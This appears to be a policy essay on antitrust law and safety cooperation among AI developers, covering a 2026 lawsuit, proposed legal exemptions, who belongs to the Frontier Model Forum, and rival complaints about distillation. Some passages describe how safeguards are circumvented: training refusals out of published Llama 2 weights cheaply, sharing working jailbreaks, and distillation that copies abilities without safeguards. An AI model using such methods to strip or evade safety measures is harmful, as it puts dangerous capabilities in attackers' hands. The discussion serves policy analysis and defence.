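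Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation. This concession is sensible, because American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government, even for rules that would benefit them. The complaint is about what the companies may agree among themselves. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs therefore accept that AI may be very dangerous, but don't trust the companies to slow it down.

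The plaintiffs will probably find the agreement hardest to prove. Four executives can support the same idea without promising one another anything, and their public statements set no dates or limits. Anthropic later delayed its own training, but a company may do that alone. Under *Twombly*, the plaintiffs need facts suggesting that the companies acted together, and public enthusiasm may not be enough.

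Public statements can still cause legal trouble. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, of using a call with investors to propose an end to a price war with its only rival. Valassis settled, although the rival had not accepted the offer. In the AI case, three companies publicly welcomed the proposal on the same day, and some had been privately discussing a standards body for weeks. If the case goes far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal messages, those may contain evidence of a plan or proof that the companies never agreed on anything.

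The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. A subscriber pays for the models available that month and can cancel if dissatisfied. The plaintiffs sued six days after the statements, when a slowdown had hardly had time to affect anyone. Even later, they would have to estimate how good the models would have been if the companies had not agreed to slow down.

The possible damages are modest compared with the companies' revenue. Suppose 50 million people paid $20 a month, and a slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less for six months. They would lose $300 million, and triple damages would be $900 million, or about five days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company might worry more about an order to stop coordinating or having to hand over years of internal messages.

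The court seems not to have published a ruling on the claims by early December. The suit may well fail, but it has already given developers' lawyers a concrete reason to be careful about what their chief executives say in public.

### Comparing the remedies

The proposed remedies differ in how much cooperation they would protect, and in how easily companies could misuse them.

| Remedy | What it would protect | Main gap | Risk of abuse |
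|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC | Kinds of cooperation that the agencies say they would not challenge | States and private plaintiffs can still sue, and later officials can withdraw it | Low, because the agencies could still act against misconduct |
| Business review letter | One specific plan that the companies describe to the Justice Department | The same, and the department can change its mind | Low, because officials see the plan first |
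| The existing statute on joint research | Joint research and testing, with the rule of reason and lower damages | Does not cover limits on sales | Fairly low, though research meetings can drift into business plans |
| The existing statute on cybersecurity sharing | Exchanges of signs of an attack and ways to defend against it | Poor fit for other AI dangers, and Congress keeps letting it lapse | Low, because it covers a narrow subject |
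| The exemption in the July 2026 bill | Sharing information about serious AI risks, and agreeing to delay | Companies must prove good faith | Low for sharing, much higher for delays |
| A law that requires a pause | Compliance with the law's own terms | Does not cover any extra restriction the companies agree on | Companies may lobby for terms that suit them |

New guidance would be the quickest general remedy. In the old guidelines, the agencies promised not to challenge most collaborations if the companies together had 20% of the market or less, or if at least three comparable research efforts existed outside the group. The leading AI developers could rarely meet either condition, so new guidance would have to focus on what they share. It could state, for example, that the agencies will not object if companies exchange jailbreaks but leave out prices, customers and release dates.

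The Justice Department can answer harder questions in a business review letter because the letter concerns one plan. It can say that it has no present intention to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to say either. Just Security objects that the process often takes months, which is too long when a model has just shown a dangerous ability. But in March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about Covid-19 collaborations within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make the same promise for AI, and developers could ask for a letter about a standing procedure before an emergency occurs.

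The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives stronger protection to joint research. Companies that notify the agencies of a joint venture can limit a successful plaintiff to actual damages rather than triple damages, and courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks the statute would probably cover joint red-teaming methods and technical benchmarks. But its protection depends on a contract, so an engineer's urgent message to a friend at another company would not qualify. The statute also protects standards bodies, but only if their procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal. Three developers who wrote rules in private would struggle to meet that requirement.

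The statute excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product, so it would not protect a pause. Felstead suggests a narrow amendment for pauses that respond to a specific danger, provided the process is transparent, has a time limit and allows for review.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further than the research statute, because it exempts the exchanges it covers from antitrust law altogether. In early December it was still in force but due to expire on 11 December (DiMolfetta). *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the law has lapsed a handful of times in two years and that a House spending bill introduced on 8 December would briefly extend it again. Companies can hardly rely on the exemption for a long-term exchange when it may expire within days.

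The July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would create a similar exemption for AI. It covers six kinds of risk, including theft of a model by a hostile country, help with weapons, loss of control, and AI that improves itself in a dangerous way. Companies could share information about these risks if they acted in good faith and had almost no other purpose, which they would have to prove if sued. Recipients would need internal controls to stop staff from using the information for anything else.

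The proposal widened with each version. The Law Reform Institute's draft of May 2025 protected only the exchange of information and assistance. Latta's amendment of June 2026 added exchanges meant to coordinate delays. The July bill would protect the agreements themselves, including agreements to limit the development, training or release of AI.

The bill's safeguards on delays are limited. Companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction, but would not have to wait for approval. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so customers and smaller developers might never learn why a product was late. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, but not one that worked as intended, even if it greatly harmed competition.

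The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) says that price-fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal. However, the bill's text applies its explicit list of such conduct only to exchanges of information, not to agreed delays. A company that used a delay to divide up customers would probably fail the requirement to act only for safety, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by applying the list to both.

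Congress could also split the bill into one on sharing and one on delays. The first would mostly confirm what is already lawful and protect companies from private lawsuits that guidance can't prevent. The second would permit conduct that courts have good reason to condemn. If Congress wanted to allow such delays, officials should at least have to approve each one, publish the notice without its dangerous details, and set an end date. Felstead's proposed amendment to the research statute includes similar conditions.

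A legal duty to pause would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also let elected officials decide how much competition to give up for safety, a decision the Supreme Court would not leave to the engineers. But if the law required a 30-day pause and the companies privately agreed on 60 days, Section 1 would still apply to their agreement on the extra 30.

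## Developers left outside the arrangements

An antitrust exemption would make cooperation safer for companies that already want it, but it would not bring in anyone else. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have joined or founded every major arrangement between AI developers. Most of their competitors, including several Chinese companies whose models anyone can download, belong to one or none.

### Who takes part

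The table covers the Frontier Model Forum, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the commitments companies made around the 2024 Seoul summit. The last column shows which companies had published a safety policy, according to a December 2025 count by the evaluation group METR.

| Developer | Forum | Planned Standards Authority | Seoul commitments | Safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
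| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (US) | Members | Founders | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft (US) | Members | No role reported | Yes | Yes |
| Meta (US) | Member | Not expected in the first round | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (US) | No | No role reported | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia (US) | No | No role reported | Yes, added later | Yes |
| Cohere (Canada) | No | No role reported; its chief executive objects | Yes | Yes |
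| Mistral AI (France) | No | No role reported | Yes | No |
| Zhipu AI (China) | No | No role reported | Yes | No |
| MiniMax (China) | No | No role reported | Yes, added later | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu (China) | No | No role reported | No | No |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the same six companies as in 2024. The entries for the Standards Authority are based on reports from September 2026, when its founders had not decided who else could join. The UK government last added companies to the official Seoul list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that the additions included more Chinese companies.

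The Seoul commitments have the most signatories and require the least. Each company promised to publish a safety policy, but according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), only 12 of the 20 signatories had done so. The other eight included Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Signing also does not give a company access to anyone else's warnings. If Anthropic, another signatory, finds a jailbreak that works on Mistral's models, the commitments do not oblige it to tell Mistral.

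### What a gap costs

Suppose seven developers' models share a weakness, and six of the developers receive a warning and fix it. If each attacker picks one model at random and gives up when it refuses, the fixes stop about 86% of attacks. If attackers keep trying models until one works, the fixes stop none. Real attackers fall between these two cases, and the most determined ones, who worry developers most, are closest to the second.

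Leaving a developer out of the arrangements matters only if its model is good enough for an attacker's purpose. If its models can't help anyone make a weapon, the developer doesn't urgently need a warning about that ability. But if it is six months behind the frontier, it may need the warning in six months, and other developers may have forgotten to send it by then.

Many of the companies in the table, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have published the weights of at least some models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. When a company offers a model only through its own service, it can repair a fault for every user at once. A company that has published the weights can release a corrected version, but the old copies remain in use.

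People who hold the weights may not need a jailbreak, because they can train the refusals out of the model. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2 models with less than $200 of computing. A warning about a jailbreak prompt is therefore of limited use to a developer that publishes its weights. That developer most needs to know, before publication, that models of a certain strength have acquired a dangerous ability. For example, developer A might discover in March that certain training data makes a model good at growing viruses, while developer D plans to publish a similar model in May. If A tells D in April, D can remove the data before publishing, but if A waits until June, D will already have released the model.

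Companies are least willing to discuss dangerous abilities with outsiders, which makes it hard for the existing channels to share this information with developers who don't belong to them. A developer can do some of the testing alone. Before OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, it trained a version of the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of its own threshold for high risk. Smaller developers may lack the experts to run such a test, or may not know which abilities to test for.

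### Sharing warnings with non-members

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies with a record of safety work, which they can demonstrate through documentation, safety reviews and research, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Members have good reason to require this record, because they would be sharing working jailbreaks with any company they admit. However, a developer with a poor safety record is likely to have weaker safeguards and a greater need for warnings.

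Outside companies may not need to join the Frontier Model Forum to take part in its information sharing. Meserole calls the Forum's information-sharing agreement a "side agreement", which suggests that non-members could sign it or something similar. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It did not say which companies, what they would receive or when the pilot would begin.

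The Frontier Model Forum does not seem to have announced a partner or a result since then. The last update on its *FMF Information Sharing* page is a May 2026 brief about sharing, reporting and response. A pilot could be running in private, and the Forum might be keeping quiet to protect a nervous partner. But a non-member that wanted to take part would have no public terms to read.

SpaceXAI looks like the easiest developer to add first. It trains frontier models, METR includes its safety policy in its count, and it is American, so export-control law should cause fewer difficulties. Mistral and Cohere would be somewhat harder to add because they are not American, and a Chinese developer would be hardest.

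The Forum could also send urgent warnings to outsiders without admitting them to the full exchange. A non-member would name a security contact and promise to keep the warnings confidential. It would not get the members' collections of attacks, but it might receive a description of a serious flaw and a suggested fix, which is much more than it learns now.

### How rivals came to share information about distillation

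The best-documented private exchange between the leading developers concerns companies outside the Forum. It began with public complaints about distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the congressional committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of free-riding on the work of OpenAI and other American developers. The same day, Google's threat researchers reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to extract Gemini's reasoning.

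Anthropic followed on 23 February with the most detailed accusation. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, focusing on skills such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. Anthropic said it was sharing technical signs of the campaigns with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. These claims rest on Anthropic's own records, so outsiders can't check how it connected the accounts to the three companies.

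Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which could easily be a busy customer's usage. The campaign becomes visible only when someone notices that many accounts use the same payment details, internet addresses or unusual prompts. Sharing information is useful because a distiller that divides its requests evenly among three companies leaves each with a third of the evidence. If one company identifies a reseller of fraudulent accounts, the other two can search their own records for it.

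On 6 April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing such information through the Forum to detect attempts that broke their terms of service. In a shorter version of the report, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Neither version reports how many accounts the exchange had exposed or whether it had stopped any campaign.

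In June, Meserole asked Congress for clearer legal guidance on distillation in particular, because the members had so far discussed only how to identify it.

### Protecting safety or protecting sales

Meserole testified that distillation is a safety risk because it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals could quickly acquire abilities that hackers linked to their governments would use against the United States, he argued, and if a rival then published its model, criminals everywhere could use them too. He cited a think tank's report that attackers had already used DeepSeek's models.

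The safety argument for blocking distillation has merit, but it is stronger for some abilities than for others. Copying a model's skill at finding software flaws could endanger people in a way that copying its skill at writing pleasant emails would not. Distillation can also pass on some caution, since the copied answers may include refusals, and the developer doing the copying can add its own safeguards. Blocking distillation mostly delays the spread of dangerous abilities, because a capable developer will probably reach them later by itself.

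The commercial case is at least as strong. Bloomberg reports that American companies fear imitations will undercut their prices and take their customers. It also cites one anonymous source for US officials' estimate that distillation costs Silicon Valley developers billions of dollars in annual profit. Tech Brew's *AI’s biggest rivals unite against China* also focuses on these losses and the spread of cheaper Chinese models. The companies' terms of service forbid customers to build competing models from the answers, however careful those customers are about safety, whereas a rule written only for safety would allow careful developers to do so.

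Both motives are probably real, but they are hard to separate. Coding and tool use, the skills in Anthropic's complaint, are among the most profitable things a model can do and are also the basis of automated hacking.

The response to distillation could also affect developers that did not use it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that the US trade representative viewed Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. Supporters of open models warned that this view could lead to restrictions on all models with published weights. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness".

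A model that learns from Claude's answers may also learn some of Claude's weaknesses, so a jailbreak found in Claude might be unusually likely to work on the imitation. The companies have not discussed this possibility in public, and nobody seems to have tested it well. If it is true, the companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude are among those that most need its warnings, but after February they are among the least likely to get them.

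### Contact between Chinese and Western developers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with official backing. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, make their models more transparent and support research on frontier risks. Much of this resembles what Western companies had promised the White House the year before. The Chinese text lacks the central promise from Seoul, to set a threshold for intolerable risk and stop if the company can't stay below it. It also creates no means of warning developers abroad.

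Western and Chinese AI experts have occasionally met directly. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came mainly from universities and other state-backed institutions. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, has brought together scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao to agree on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. At a conference in Singapore in April 2025, researchers from the leading American developers worked with colleagues from Tsinghua University and elsewhere on shared research priorities.

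These meetings let people get to know one another and agree on which dangers matter. They are poorly suited to urgent warnings because most of the Chinese participants don't run a developer's safety team and the meetings are months apart.

Work on technical standards offers more regular contact. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October that the Chinese company Ant Group had joined. OpenAI and Anthropic helped to found the organisation, which develops open standards for AI agents. Its 305 members work on making agents compatible and secure. This is a less sensitive subject than dangerous abilities, but it gives Chinese and American engineers a reason to keep talking.

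Laws on each side make private warnings harder. The United States put Zhipu AI on its Entity List in January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. An American company may therefore need a licence to send Zhipu technical information that isn't public. The rules generally don't cover published information, so a developer could post a description of a flaw publicly but need legal advice before sending Zhipu an unpublished one.

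Chinese rules have a similar effect. Since 2021, companies that make network products have had to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. Nobody may give details of an undisclosed vulnerability to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, but an American developer would have to assume that a warning sent to a Chinese rival could soon reach the Chinese government.

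The authorities take this seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in much of the world's software. The engineer told the foundation that maintains it, as security researchers normally do, which let the maintainers prepare a fix. The ministry then suspended a threat-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. A Chinese engineer who finds a flaw that also affects Claude or ChatGPT would probably consider this case when deciding whom to tell.

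Commercial restrictions also separate Chinese developers from Western ones. OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. Chinese developers therefore have no authorised way to test OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Western companies can download many Chinese models, and Anthropic included models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in the simulations it ran on its rivals' models. Anthropic published the results, so the Chinese developers could read them.

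Publication is for now the most dependable way to reach these developers, and it works well for test methods, fixes and general descriptions of a danger. Anthropic's public test tools, for example, are as available in Beijing as in London. Nobody should publish a jailbreak that still works or a method of making a weapon, so those cases would need a private contact that the US and Chinese governments had approved in advance. The hotline the two governments are discussing could eventually provide one, though developers would still have to decide whether they trusted the people at the other end.

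### Rules that other companies wrote

Smaller developers complain instead that the leading American companies will write rules for everyone. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, agrees that AI needs safeguards and warns that AI is lowering the cost of cyberattacks faster than defences improve. But in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he objects to "a handful of select, market-dominant AI companies" setting both the standards and the speed of progress.

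Gomez gives two historical examples. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms whose credit ratings counted under its rules, but never published criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. In 1985, European car makers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were complex and dangerous, so manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

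The first example applies to the Standards Authority's plan to decide who may audit AI companies. If it approved a few auditors and never explained how others could qualify, it would repeat the mistake. The example is less relevant to safety tests for developers, because the rating firms were the judges, not the companies being judged. The second example is closer to the argument over open models, since closed developers also say that safety requires them to keep control of their product. In 2002 the European Commission replaced the car rules with stricter ones that gave independent garages better access to technical information, and cars did not become unsafe as a result. The comparison is limited, though, because an unsafe model, unlike a badly repaired car, can be copied many times.

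Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere sells to banks and governments that might otherwise buy from the companies he criticises. He does not oppose common rules as such. Fortune (2026) reports him saying that leaders and AI executives at the G7 largely agreed that democratic countries should coordinate on standards. Cohere had by then announced a deal to buy the German company Aleph Alpha, and he wants countries outside the United States to have a say.

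Developers that publish weights worry that a standard designed for companies like Anthropic might require them to monitor their users, cut off dangerous ones and repair faults within a week. No developer can do these things for a model that people run on their own computers, so the rule would amount to a ban on publishing weights, even if it never mentioned them. According to Axios, critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, have warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture.

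Dario Amodei replies that these limits are what make open models harder to keep safe. If nobody can withdraw a model that helps people build weapons, a rule that accounts for this isn't unfair. This argument is convincing for models with such abilities but much weaker for others. Open models also have safety benefits that closed ones lack, because researchers can examine and modify them freely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

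The leading companies are also less united than the word "cartel" implies. Anthropic had supported a Massachusetts safety bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general seek penalties. In July, OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. Meta, a Forum member, has its own doubts about the standards plan. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), citing Business Insider, says that in August Mark Zuckerberg urged President Trump to choose appointees who shared his light-touch approach, but didn't ask him to drop the plan. Disagreement among big companies doesn't help a small one, though, if the big companies can all afford whatever they eventually agree on.

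Governments are also outside these arrangements. On 29 September, the heads of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) complained in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that it left audits to the companies' own boards, gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions, and excluded governments of the Global South. A week earlier, 21 countries and the European Union had called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan reports.

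The Authority's founders could address much of the complaint without giving up strict standards. They could publish draft rules, answer objections in writing and give developers of open models a vote on the rules that affect them. They could also state what a model must not be able to do and let each developer choose how to prove it. A developer of closed models might rely partly on monitoring its users, but a developer of open models would have to show, as OpenAI tried to in 2025, that its model stays below the danger threshold even after someone has removed the safeguards.
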